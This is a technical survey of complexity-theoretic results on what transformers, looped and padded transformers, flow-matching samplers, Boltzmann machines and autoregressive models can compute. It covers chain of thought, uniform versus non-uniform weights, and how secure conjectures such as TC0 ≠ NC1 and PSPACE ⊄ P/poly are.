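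As in the previous section's imitation of recurrent networks, the transformer writes the output of one gate per token and uses attention to look up the gate's inputs from earlier tokens. Each token's position encoding, which is part of the network's weights, contains the gate's type, its number and the numbers of its two inputs. A gate's number takes O(log n) bits, so vectors with O(log n) entries are enough. The small network after the attention step combines the two input bits according to the gate's type. For example, the 28-gate parity circuit from the first section becomes a chain of 28 tokens.

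A transformer needs no more layers to compute a gate nine levels deep than a gate at the bottom, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The gain comes from the content of the tokens. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as a real chain of thought would have needed, and did no better than when it answered immediately.

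With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly. The class is P/poly because the position encodings can describe a different circuit for each n. With weights that do not depend on n, Merrill and Sabharwal obtained exactly P, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). At constant precision, the chain of thought adds power unconditionally, because P/poly contains parity and AC0 does not. At log precision, proving that it adds power requires assuming TC0 ≠ P/poly, which is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1 because P/poly contains NC1.

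### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5. The input is a list of swaps, each exchanging the objects in two positions, and the task is to decide whether every object ends where it began.

| Swap | start | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | ABCDE | BACDE | BECDA | BEDCA | AEDCB | ABDCE | ABCDE |

A transformer with a chain of thought can write the bottom row, one arrangement per token. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries in the weights covers every case, however long the list of swaps is.

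To find the final arrangement in one pass, the transformer would have to use a constant-depth circuit. Barrington's theorem shows why this is unlikely. It translates any NC1 circuit into a list of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle depends on a single input bit. The whole list leaves the objects in place if the circuit outputs 0 and moves all five round a fixed cycle if it outputs 1.

The important case is an AND gate. Suppose list F applies the cycle σ when f is true and does nothing otherwise, and list G does the same for g with the cycle τ. The list for f AND g performs F, then G, then undoes F, then undoes G. If f is false, F does nothing, and G and its inverse cancel. If g is false, F and its inverse cancel. If both are true, the result is σ, then τ, then σ⁻¹, then τ⁻¹. With σ = 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ = 1→3→5→4→2→1, this is 1→3→2→5→4→1, another cycle through all five positions.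 The combined list can therefore serve as input to the next AND gate, after renaming the positions if necessary. NOT needs only one more fixed shuffle, which can be merged into the last shuffle on the list.

Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth ten needs 4¹⁰ shuffles, or about a million, and one of depth log₂ n needs n². Each cycle of five objects is a series of four swaps, so the list can consist of swaps alone. A constant-depth circuit can write out this list, so if TC0 contained the swapping problem, it would contain all of NC1. With four objects or fewer, combining shuffles in this way eventually yields only the shuffle that leaves every object in place, and the problem lies in TC0.

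The limit on one-pass transformers therefore depends on TC0 ≠ NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on a separation of this kind for a hardness result about training and calls that separation widely believed but unproved.

A chain of n tokens solves the problem, but under the same assumption a chain of O(log n) tokens does not, because a transformer with a chain that short stays in TC0. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends this bound to longer chains. Xu and Sato split a chain of (log n)ᵏ tokens into blocks of log n tokens and simulate each block by trying all its possible transcripts in parallel. This gives a majority circuit of depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ⁻¹.

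They compare this with a looped transformer, which sends its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly and writes nothing. A looped transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so 1,024 shuffles become 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one. If TC0 ≠ NC1, log n loops therefore achieve something that log n written tokens cannot. (Xu and Sato also give tasks that favour a randomised chain of thought, such as sampling almost uniformly from the solutions to a problem.)

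### Pause tokens

The model that wrote dots gained nothing from them, but filler can help in principle. A pause token is a filler symbol, such as "...", appended to the input. It carries no information but gives the transformer another position at which to compute. The transformer processes all pause tokens in parallel at each layer, so they add width to the computation but not depth.

London and Kanade prove that with polynomially many pause tokens, constant-precision transformers of logarithmic width compute exactly AC0. Each pause token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers evaluate one layer of gates. The first copies values onto the wire tokens, and the second combines them at the gate tokens. At log precision, attention can compare a count with a threshold, so the same method gives exactly TC0.

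Without pause tokens, these constant-precision transformers cannot solve every problem in AC0. Attention among n tokens needs about n² small circuits per layer, so a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any such transformer, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. A counting argument shows that such problems exist. For n = 1,024, consider functions that depend on only the first 30 bits of the input. Each is a lookup table with 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, entries, so there are 2 to the power 1.07 billion such functions. A circuit with n² two-input gates, about a million, can be described in about 44 million bits, so most of these functions have no circuit that small. But each has a constant-depth circuit with about n³ gates, so problems built from such functions are in AC0.

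The gain from pause tokens is thus unconditional, provided the weights can be chosen freely for each n. The counting argument proves that a suitable table exists but doesn't give a program that produces one for every n. London and Kanade prove a weaker result for uniform families, with a fixed number of layers and 2^((log n)ᶜ) pause tokens, which grows faster than any polynomial when c > 1.

London and Kanade leave open whether pause tokens strictly help at log precision, citing the weakness of known lower bounds for TC0. An earlier theorem of Li and colleagues implies that pause tokens do strictly help when weights are freely chosen, so only the uniform case remains open. The theorem shows that log-precision transformers of logarithmic width compute strictly less than those of polynomial width, which compute all of TC0. London and Kanade's transformers with pause tokens also compute all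 of TC0, so they are strictly stronger than the logarithmic-width transformers in the theorem.

### Counting the layers

Communication arguments like the one with Alice and Bob give unconditional limits of another kind. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a single attention layer that receives the tables of two functions and must output f(g(x)). If each table has n entries, the layer fails whenever H(d + 1)p < n log n, where H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel), d is the width and p is the number of bits per number. A layer with 32 heads, width 4,096 and 16-bit numbers therefore fails when each table has more than about 124,000 entries.

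In the proof, one person holds f, another holds g, and a third holds x and must compute f(g(x)) after one message from each of the others. The person with f doesn't know which entry matters, so must send almost the whole table of f's values. The argument would no longer work with a second layer, because that would allow a second round of messages.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives the first unconditional bound for more than one layer. The problem is to look up entries in L tables, where each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The table needed last comes first in the prompt and is the largest. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind most language models, each token sees only the tokens before it, so the positions that hold this table are processed without information about which entries will be needed. The paper shows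 that a decoder with L layers needs width or precision that grows polynomially with n, while one with L + 1 layers needs only polylogarithmically many parameters. A single layer is also enough if the transformer writes L intermediate results.

The proof follows the messages between positions from layer to layer. At each stage it keeps a large set of possible contents for the early tables that no later position can yet distinguish. After L layers, the last position must give the same answer for every member of the set, but the set is too large for all its members to have the same correct answer.

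Composing a fixed number of tables is an AC0 problem, so no argument about TC0 could have produced this result. The result separates L layers from L + 1 only because it keeps the width small, and it also depends on the order in which tokens see each other. An encoder, in which every token sees every other, can merge neighbouring tables in pairs and needs only about log L layers. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

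The theorem applies when Hdp is at most n^(2⁻⁴ᴸ), where d is now the width of each head. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With 32 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 2¹⁶, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. It proves, without relying on any conjecture, that depth and written steps can be necessary, but it sets no limit on a two-layer transformer of practical size.

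### Image generators that take many steps

Flow matching is a method of generating images. It starts from random noise x₀ and takes K small steps, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + vᵢ/K, where a network called the backbone computes the direction vᵢ from the current image. When the image must show the solution to a puzzle, taking more of these steps does not necessarily add steps of reasoning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* that if the backbone is in AC0 or TC0, the whole sampler stays in the same class, even if K grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The result requires that the backbone's output be bounded and that a change of size δ in its input change its output by at most Lδ, for some constant L.

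The proof replaces the K steps with a few rounds of parallel work, starting from a guess at the whole path from noise to image. Each round computes the directions at all K points of the current path at once and adds them up to get a better path. After r rounds, the error is about Lʳ/r! times its initial size, apart from rounding. For L = 2, this factor is 0.0003 after ten rounds, whatever K is.

This shortcut saves no time for the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They estimate L at about 400 for one trained model, and 400ʳ/r! falls below 1 only after about 1,080 rounds. Their samplers take 50 or 100 steps, so running them directly is quicker. The theorem limits samplers whose number of steps grows with the problem while L stays fixed.

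Self-conditioning removes the limit. At each step, the network also receives its previous guess at the finished image, xᵢ + (1 − i/K)vᵢ. Unlike x, this guess can change completely from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues use the guess to store an ordinary program's memory, and each call to the network advances the program by one step. With a backbone in AC0, such a sampler can solve every problem in P/poly in polynomially many steps. In at most exponentially many steps, it can solve every problem in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and polynomial-length advice.

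Here the PSPACE problem can fill the whole input, because the guessed image has polynomially many entries. For the small recurrent networks in the previous section, the problem had to fit into the last few bits of a long input.

For an AC0 backbone, the gap between the two samplers is unconditional because parity is in P/poly but not in AC0. For a TC0 backbone, the gap holds if TC0 ≠ NC1. One task in the paper presents the five-object problem as a picture in which the sampler must colour five lines that repeatedly change places. In the P/poly case, the self-conditioned model still meets all the conditions of the theorem about plain flow matching, so the feedback alone accounts for the difference. The PSPACE/poly result is less directly comparable because taking exponentially many steps violates the theorem's condition on precision.

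### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-valued units that assigns an energy H(v, h) to each setting of its visible units v and hidden units h, and settings with lower energy are more probable. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one hidden layer and no connections between hidden units, while a deep Boltzmann machine has at least two hidden layers. Both can represent any function if they are allowed to be exponentially large. *Going deep, reaching further* (Reinhart and De les Coves, 2026) examines what they can represent at polynomial size.

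Their main example is a function of a graph. Each node takes the value +1 or −1, and each edge contributes the product of the values at its two ends. The function's value is the smallest total that any choice of node values achieves. For a triangle it is −1, because at most two of the three edges can join opposite values. Finding this minimum is NP-hard for general graphs, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. A deep Boltzmann machine of polynomial size can represent the function. Its visible units describe the graph, and its lowest energy over all settings of the hidden units equals the minimum, up to a constant.

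In a restricted machine, the hidden units don't interact. Once the visible units are fixed, a program can find the lowest energy in polynomial time by choosing the lower-energy value for each hidden unit separately. If restricted machines of polynomial size represented the function for every n, their weights would be advice that lets this program solve an NP-hard problem, and NP would lie in P/poly. By the Karp-Lipton theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. This hierarchy extends NP by allowing a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", and a collapse would mean that the levels above the second contain no additional problems.

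The proof uses weights as advice, as the theorem about recurrent networks does, but "represent" has a weaker meaning here. The transformers and samplers above output the answer, while the deep Boltzmann machine only defines it through an energy function, and finding it still requires a search over the hidden units. No efficient program can do this search on all graphs unless P = NP, by the same argument that makes the function useful for the separation.

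Reinhart and De les Coves also compare shallow machines with each other. A machine whose energy can include terms involving k + 1 units can represent functions that a machine with terms of at most k units needs exponential size to represent. The result assumes a limit on the size of the weights, but it relies on communication bounds, so it needs no unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

### Distributions that are hard to write from left to right

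A language model also has to assign probabilities to strings, and doing so one token at a time can limit which distributions it can represent. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies models that compute the probability of each next token in polynomial time. The weights may differ for each length n and may come from any amount of training, or even from an oracle, but their size must be polynomial in n. If NP ⊄ P/poly, there are distributions that no such model can represent, even though a simple program can score any complete string.

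Suppose each string in a language is a logical formula followed by either a star or values for its variables that make it true. The star gives formulas that are never true a valid ending, and all valid endings of a formula are equally likely. The formula (a OR NOT b OR c) AND (a OR NOT d) is true for eight settings with a = 1 and three with a = 0, so it has 12 valid endings including the star, and the probability of a star after it should be 1/12. For a formula that is never true, this probability should be 1. A model with the right next-token probabilities would therefore decide whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. Checking a finished string, by contrast, only requires putting the values into the formula.

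Lin and colleagues describe three ways around this limitation, each with a drawback. A model that scores whole strings can represent the distribution but cannot sample from it efficiently in general. A model with hidden variables can choose the values first and then write a formula that they satisfy, but it may be unable to compute the probability of the result. A lookup table has neither problem but needs exponentially many parameters.

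If one program with fixed weights must handle all lengths, P ≠ NP is enough for a similar result. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) starts with a polynomial-time next-token model and keeps only the outputs that pass a polynomial-time test. If P ≠ NP, then in some cases no polynomial-time next-token model can produce exactly the remaining strings.

A model that only generates text, however, does not have to compute exact probabilities, so *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) requires only that each step sample the next token efficiently, with a small error allowed. The standard example, which the paper credits to Wu, is a number followed by its prime factors, such as "11413 = 101 × 113". An ordinary program can choose two primes, multiply them and print the product first, but a next-token model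 that has just written the product must factor it to continue. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that if factoring is hard even for random products of two primes, then for large enough numbers the output of any efficient next-token model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, from the correct distribution.

The same obstacle arises with any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Assuming that one-way functions exist is a stronger assumption than Lin and colleagues make, but the result covers more models and tolerates errors.

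Enough private memory removes the obstacle. Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler without memory can replace one with k bits of memory if its circuit is about 2ᵏ times as large. Replacing 20 bits this way takes a circuit about a million times as large, but for the 2,048 bits of two large primes, this replacement would need a circuit far too large for any computer to run. A model that first writes the primes in a hidden chain of thought has this memory, and can then print the product and the factors. Being able to insert tokens anywhere also removes the obstacle, because the model can write the factors first and then put the product in front of them.

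| Weaker model and its class | Stronger model and its class | Assumption | Separating problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-precision transformer, one pass: inside AC0 | The same with polynomially many written tokens: P/poly | None | Parity |
| Log-precision transformer, one pass: inside TC0 | The same with n written tokens: inside P/poly | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Swaps of five objects |
| Log-precision transformer, log n written tokens: inside TC0 | Looped transformer, log n loops: majority circuits of logarithmic depth | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Swaps of five objects |
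| Constant-precision transformer of logarithmic width: strictly inside AC0 | The same with polynomially many pause tokens: AC0 | None, if weights are free for each n | A large lookup table on a few input bits |
| Decoder with L layers and small width | Decoder with L + 1 layers, or one layer and L written tokens | None | A chain of L table lookups |
| Flow matching, AC0 backbone: AC0 | With self-conditioning: P/poly, or PSPACE/poly in exponentially many steps | None | Parity |
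| Flow matching, TC0 backbone: TC0 | With self-conditioning: as above | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Five lines that change places |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine: functions computable in polynomial time with advice | Deep Boltzmann machine: includes NP-hard functions | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Lowest total on a graph |
| Next-token model with polynomially many parameters | Model that scores whole strings | NP ⊄ P/poly | Formulas with values that make them true |
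| Left-to-right sampler without private memory | Sampler that can insert tokens anywhere | Factoring is hard, or another one-way function exists | A number followed by its prime factors |

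## Uniform and non-uniform classes: what network weights count as

Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P/poly if their weights can differ freely from one input length to the next. This includes problems that no computer program can solve, because the weights can then contain facts that are impossible to compute.

### An undecidable problem with tiny circuits

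Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give a standard example in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. We can number all computer programs that take no input. The halting language consists of the strings of N ones for which program N eventually stops.

No program can decide this language. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops". The prediction would be wrong either way.

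Yet the language has very small circuits. If program N stops, the circuit for inputs of length N is a single AND gate over all N bits. Otherwise, the circuit always outputs 0. These circuits form a family of polynomial size, so the language is in P/poly, and even in non-uniform AC0.

The proof doesn't show which of the two circuits is correct for a given N, and no single program can produce the right one for every N. For some N, we can easily find out. If we run program N and it stops, the AND gate is right, and a mathematician may be able to prove that some other program loops forever. A short program could even contain the correct choices for the first thousand lengths, stored as a list of a thousand bits.

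### One network, or one for each length

"A transformer solves this problem" can mean that one set of weights θ gives the right answer at every input length, or that for every length n some set of weights θₙ gives the right answer at that length.

If the weights may change with n, they fit the definition of advice exactly. The program that runs the network is the same for every n, and it receives θₙ, which depends on n but not on the input. For the halting language, θₙ needs to encode only one bit, which records whether program n halts.

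Li and colleagues obtain P/poly because they define their transformers in this non-uniform way. For a circuit with a million gates, the gate list in their position encodings takes 63 million bits, or 63 bits per gate (three 20-bit numbers and 3 bits for the type). The definition does not require a program that can produce the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use one transformer for all lengths and obtain P. They allow only position encodings that a program can compute in time O(log n), and their construction also works without any. The transformer simulates a Turing machine rather than evaluating a circuit. A Turing machine is a simple model of a program in which a head moves along a tape of memory cells according to a finite table of rules. The table has the same size for every n, so it fits into fixed weights. Like the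 recurrent networks that simulate a program, the transformer writes down each step, including which way the head moves.

The transformer must also read the symbol in the head's current cell. An attention operation that averages the recorded moves gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens so far. Cell 3 therefore appears as 3/10 after ten tokens but as 3/50 after fifty. To remove this difference, the transformer forms the vectors (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/50, 1/50, −3/50, −1/50) and uses its existing normalisation step to rescale each to length 1. Both become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, and no other cell gives this vector. Attention can then match the two visits and retrieve the symbol most recently written in the cell.

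Conversely, an ordinary program can run such a transformer in polynomial time. If the transformer writes t tokens, there are n + t tokens in all, and each requires a pass over at most n + t others. The weights are constants inside the program. A similar program could run Li and colleagues' transformers, but it would need θₙ as an extra input, so the class would be P/poly instead of P.

The two papers also differ in precision and type of attention, but these differences do not explain the gap. Li and colleagues point out that their class becomes exactly P if an efficient program must produce θₙ from n.

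A longer chain of thought does not make up for missing advice. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers with no limit on the chain's length can simulate any program. A single such transformer still cannot solve the halting language, because a program could simulate the transformer and so solve the language too, which no program can do. A non-uniform series of transformers can solve it without a chain of thought, because the weights of the nth transformer can store whether program n halts.

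Whether a limit applies to one network or a series of networks also determines which unproved statement it depends on. For example, the quantified-formula problem is PSPACE-complete. The claim that transformers writing polynomially many tokens cannot solve it is equivalent to P ≠ PSPACE for a single transformer, and to PSPACE ⊄ P/poly for a non-uniform series.

For a single log-precision transformer that writes no tokens, the claim needs no assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal use the fact that a program with logarithmic memory can run such a transformer, and L, the class of problems such programs can solve, is strictly smaller than PSPACE. If the transformer writes n tokens, the program needs about n bits of memory, so the transformer still cannot solve some problems that require n² bits. The argument does not extend to a non-uniform series of transformers, because the program would need the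 weights as advice.

### A circuit family in one real number

A single set of weights can contain advice for every input length if a weight may have infinitely many digits. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies recurrent networks with a fixed number of units. At each step, every unit computes a weighted sum of the current input and all the units' previous values, then replaces a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1. Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown that in polynomial time, such networks solve exactly the problems in P if their weights are rational (ratios of whole numbers). Allowing arbitrary real weights expands this to exactly the problems in P/poly.

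The construction for real weights uses about 1,000 units and encodes a whole circuit family in one weight, while all the other weights are rational. Siegelmann and Sontag write each circuit as a string of the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6, separate the circuits with 8s, and read the resulting infinite string as a fraction in base 9. The network extracts one digit at a time by multiplying the fraction by 9, which moves the first digit in front of the point, and then subtracting that digit to leave the rest. It counts the 8s to find the circuit for inputs of length n, then evaluates that circuit on the input.

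The encoding avoids odd digits because the units respond continuously and cannot separate numbers that are arbitrarily close. A fraction whose first digit is 2 lies between 2/9 and 3/9, and one whose first digit is 4 lies between 4/9 and 5/9. The gap between these ranges lets the network read the digit reliably.

Cutting off every weight after a number of bits proportional to T does not change the output of a T-step computation, because each step multiplies a small error by at most a constant factor. Longer inputs need more bits, and the encoding takes many bits even for small circuits. Siegelmann and Sontag's example of a circuit with three inputs and four gates takes 26 digits in base 9, or about 82 bits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant bits, too few to encode this circuit.

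With a fixed number of bits, the special weight can contain circuits for only finitely many input lengths. It is also rational, so in polynomial time the network can solve only problems in P. If the units' values also have a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states. It can then recognise only regular languages, the problems that a program can solve in one pass over the input with a fixed amount of memory. If the number of bits instead grows with the input length n, and the bits are chosen separately for each n, they are ordinary advice.

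Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, showed that the extra power depends on how much information the weights contain. They measured this by the number of bits from which a program can produce a weight's first n digits in polynomial time. More information gives access to more problems:

| Weights | Problems the network can solve in polynomial time |
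|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Regular languages |
| Rational numbers | P |
| Real numbers whose digits a program can compute in polynomial time | P |
| Real numbers whose first n digits follow in polynomial time from about log n bits | P with advice of logarithmic length |
| Real numbers whose digits a program can compute, however slowly | The decidable problems in P/poly |
| Arbitrary real numbers | P/poly |

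The halting language shows why the time limit in this measure matters. The answers for the first million programs all follow from how many of them halt, a number of at most 20 bits. Given this number, one could run all the programs side by side until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never will. But as the number of programs increases, the wait grows faster than any computable function, so the 20 bits determine the answers without providing a usable way to obtain them.

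### Grades of uniformity

Several requirements fall between using a single set of weights for all input lengths and choosing the weights freely for each length. London and Kanade introduced one for transformers, called L-uniformity, which Svete and colleagues also use. A series of transformers is L-uniform if a program with logarithmic memory can write out the weights for each input length n, and another such program can compute the encoding of each position.

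This definition allows larger networks for longer inputs, as happens in practice. London and Kanade mention that between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the vector width of its largest model and raised the context length from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

Weights can depend on n without containing anything hard to compute. One example is the temperature τ, which softmax attention can divide its scores by. Suppose one position scores 1 higher than each of n others. Each of the others receives exp(−1/τ) times as much weight as the top position. To keep their total below a quarter of the top position's weight, τ must be less than 1/ln(4n), which is about 0.12 for a thousand positions and 0.066 for a million. Svete and colleagues let τ depend on n so that softmax can imitate average-hard attention. They leave open whether a softmax transformer with one set of weights for all lengths could do so.

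Position encodings can contain much more. Svete and colleagues study padded transformers, which receive polynomially many pause tokens and use them as the gates and wires of a circuit. If a token uses the value at position m, its encoding includes √(1/m) and √(1 − 1/m). These form a unit vector, and the inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if they refer to the same position, so attention can find position m. With log precision, two numbers per token are enough to describe the circuit's wiring.

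The class these transformers compute depends on where the encodings come from. With L-uniform encodings and log precision, it is L-uniform TC0, the class of problems whose TC0 circuits can be written out by a program with logarithmic memory. If the encodings can be chosen freely, London and Kanade's version of the construction gives all of non-uniform TC0, including the halting language. A single set of weights for all lengths gives a third version of TC0, in which a formula of first-order logic must describe the circuits. This third version lies inside L-uniform TC0, but nobody has proved that it is smaller. Such a proof would also separate the third version from L, since L contains L-uniform TC0.

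Svete and colleagues prove that these two uniform versions are equivalent for log-precision padded transformers that repeat their layers about log n times. Such a transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, since each repetition can double the length of the paths it covers. A program with logarithmic memory has polynomially many states, so running it amounts to following a path through a graph of those states. The transformer can therefore compute anything that an L-uniform program could have put into its weights.

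A transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation in a chain of thought of polynomial length. Weights that a polynomial-time program produces therefore add nothing to what a single transformer could compute this way. Other weights extend what it can compute only if they contain results that take more than polynomial time to compute.

### What limits and constructions imply about training

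A limit on non-uniform networks covers every way of obtaining the weights. If no sequence of weights θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … solves a problem at every input length, no trained sequence does, whatever the data, training method or computing time. The theorem about constant-size recurrent networks without a chain of thought gives a limit of this kind, which is why it assumes PSPACE ⊄ P/poly and not just P ≠ PSPACE.

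A limit that applies only to uniform networks is weaker than one that also covers non-uniform networks, because suitable weights might exist for every input length even if no efficient program can find them. An unusually long training run, or data from an unusual source, might then provide those weights.

A construction, on the other hand, is more useful if it is uniform, because a program can then write out the weights. A non-uniform construction may prove only that suitable weights exist, as the counting argument for pause tokens does.

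Training may not find the weights even when a uniform construction for them exists. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their simulation of a Turing machine does not show that a transformer can learn to use a chain of thought well.

Li and colleagues describe an obstacle for transformers that, like early GPT models, have a separately trained vector for each position. If all the training texts have at most 1,000 tokens, training provides no information about the vector for position 1,001. Such a network can handle longer inputs only if it has learned a method that does not use these vectors. A proof that good vectors exist for every position does not remove this obstacle.

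### Training as a source of advice

Trained weights are the output of a procedure, which can be more or less uniform. Suppose one program generates training data for each n in time polynomial in n, and another trains a network on that data, also in polynomial time. Together they compute the weights θₙ from n. If the network also runs in polynomial time, it can solve only problems in P, because a single program could generate the data, train the network and run it on an input of length n, all in polynomial time.

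Random data and random initial weights change this conclusion only slightly, by making the whole procedure a randomised program. If it answers each input correctly with probability at least 2/3, the problem is in BPP, the class of problems that polynomial-time randomised programs can solve with at least that probability on every input.

Random seeds that work for every n-bit input could serve as advice, but they would not be hard to find. If one runs the procedure 48n times with independent seeds and takes the majority answer, the probability of an error on any given input is at most e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so the probability that a random choice of seeds fails on at least one of them is at most (2/e)ⁿ. For n = 20, this bound is about 0.2%, so almost every choice works for all inputs.

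Training on labelled examples does not get around the argument if a program generates the examples, because that program is part of the procedure. A program can often produce a question together with its answer without being able to solve the problem. For example, it can create factoring questions by multiplying primes. But if polynomial-time training on these examples produced a network that could factor new numbers of any length, then generating the examples, training the network and running it would together be an efficient factoring program. If factoring is hard, such training must fail for large enough numbers.

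The argument assumes that training takes polynomial time, but this assumption rules out little at any fixed input length. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, enough to perform 1,000 operations on every possible 70-bit input. Training could therefore find advice that would take far too much computation to find again for each question. The three witnesses for testing 32-bit primes are a small example. If training time may grow faster than any polynomial, the weights are still computable, but they belong in the table's row for slowly computable numbers, and the networks could solve some decidable problems outside P.

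Data from the world, by contrast, need not come from an efficient program. Human text includes the results of calculations that took years, and scientific data include measurements of systems that may be very hard to simulate. A network could take in such results as advice. Siegelmann and Sontag justified their real weights similarly, by comparing them to physical quantities such as resistances, which affect a system's behavior even if nobody can measure them exactly and no program can compute them.

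For P and P/poly, however, any single dataset counts as a constant, no matter how large, because a program could contain all of it. Trained networks could use data to go beyond P only if the world kept supplying new, useful advice as the input length n grew, and if training could extract it. Observations could never confirm that no program can generate this advice, because any finite record of it matches the output of some program. Limits on non-uniform networks hold either way, because they apply even to networks given the best possible advice at every input length.

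## How secure the complexity assumptions are

Several limits on non-uniform networks rest on unproved conjectures, above all PSPACE ⊄ P/poly and TC0 ≠ NC1. Other widely believed conjectures about computation turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026, including the one that had been the main support for the claim that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time.

### If PSPACE had small circuits

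The best evidence for PSPACE ⊄ P/poly is what would follow if it were false. If the quantified-formula problem had polynomial-size circuits, any number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" could be reduced to two, by an argument that Karp and Lipton published in 1980.

The argument works because a circuit for this problem is easy to test. If a formula begins with "there is an x", the circuit must answer "yes" exactly when it answers "yes" to at least one of the two shorter formulas with x set to 0 or 1. If it begins with "for every x", the circuit must answer "yes" exactly when it answers "yes" to both. If no variables remain, the answer must match the formula's value. By induction on the number of variables, a circuit that passes these tests on every formula of a given length is right about all of them. A formula φ is therefore true exactly when there is a small circuit that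 passes the tests for every formula and answers "yes" to φ. This statement has one "there is" and one "for every", however many φ has, so all of PSPACE would lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Interactive proofs give an even stronger collapse. Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier with random bits and polynomial time can check any yes-answer in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. A program with polynomial memory can compute the prover's replies, so if PSPACE ⊂ P/poly, a polynomial-size circuit can too. The prover could then send that circuit as a short proof, and the verifier could run it to get the replies. If the answer were actually no, the verifier would reject with high probability whatever circuit it received. Babai, Fortnow and Lund used the same idea in 1991 to show that if all problems solvable in exponential time had polynomial-size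 circuits, their yes-answers would also have short proofs that such a verifier could check.

The board game Hex illustrates how surprising it would be if PSPACE ⊂ P/poly. Deciding who wins from a given position on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete. The obvious proof that the first player wins lists a reply to every possible line of play, which makes it exponentially long. If the inclusion held, every win for the first player would have a proof of polynomial length that a randomised program could check quickly.

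Neither collapse contradicts any known result. But if PSPACE ⊂ P/poly, then P = NP would also imply P = PSPACE, because P = NP collapses the whole polynomial hierarchy to P.

### Circuits of any fixed polynomial size

It can be proved without any assumption that, for every k, PSPACE contains a problem with no circuits of size nᵏ. The counting argument used for pause tokens shows that some lookup table with about nᵏ⁺¹ entries has no circuit of that size. A program can go through the tables in a fixed order, compare each with every circuit of size nᵏ, and stop at the first table that none of these circuits computes. It then looks up its input in that table.

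The search may go through an enormous number of tables, but it holds only one table and one circuit in memory at a time. Kannan proved in 1982 that, for every fixed k, even the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains a problem with no circuits of size n^k. If some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, that problem works for every k. Otherwise, by Karp and Lipton's theorem, the hierarchy collapses to its second level, so a hard problem from a higher level is also in the second.

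These bounds do not prove PSPACE ⊄ P/poly because the problem changes with k. The program above needs about nᵏ⁺¹ bits of memory, so no single polynomial bounds its memory use for every k. Proving PSPACE ⊄ P/poly requires a single problem that can be solved in polynomial memory but not by circuits of any polynomial size.

For the same reason, Kannan's bound cannot replace the assumption in the theorem about recurrent networks. Suppose the update circuit of a constant-size network has at most (log n)ʲ gates. On a core of m = log₂ n bits, the circuit extracted from the network has about mʲ⁺¹ gates, so it cannot solve a problem that has no circuits of size mʲ⁺². But the program for that problem uses about mʲ⁺³ bits of memory, while a constant-size network has only O(m). The network with a chain of thought would therefore have to be much larger than the one without, and comparing them would no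 longer isolate the effect of the chain of thought.

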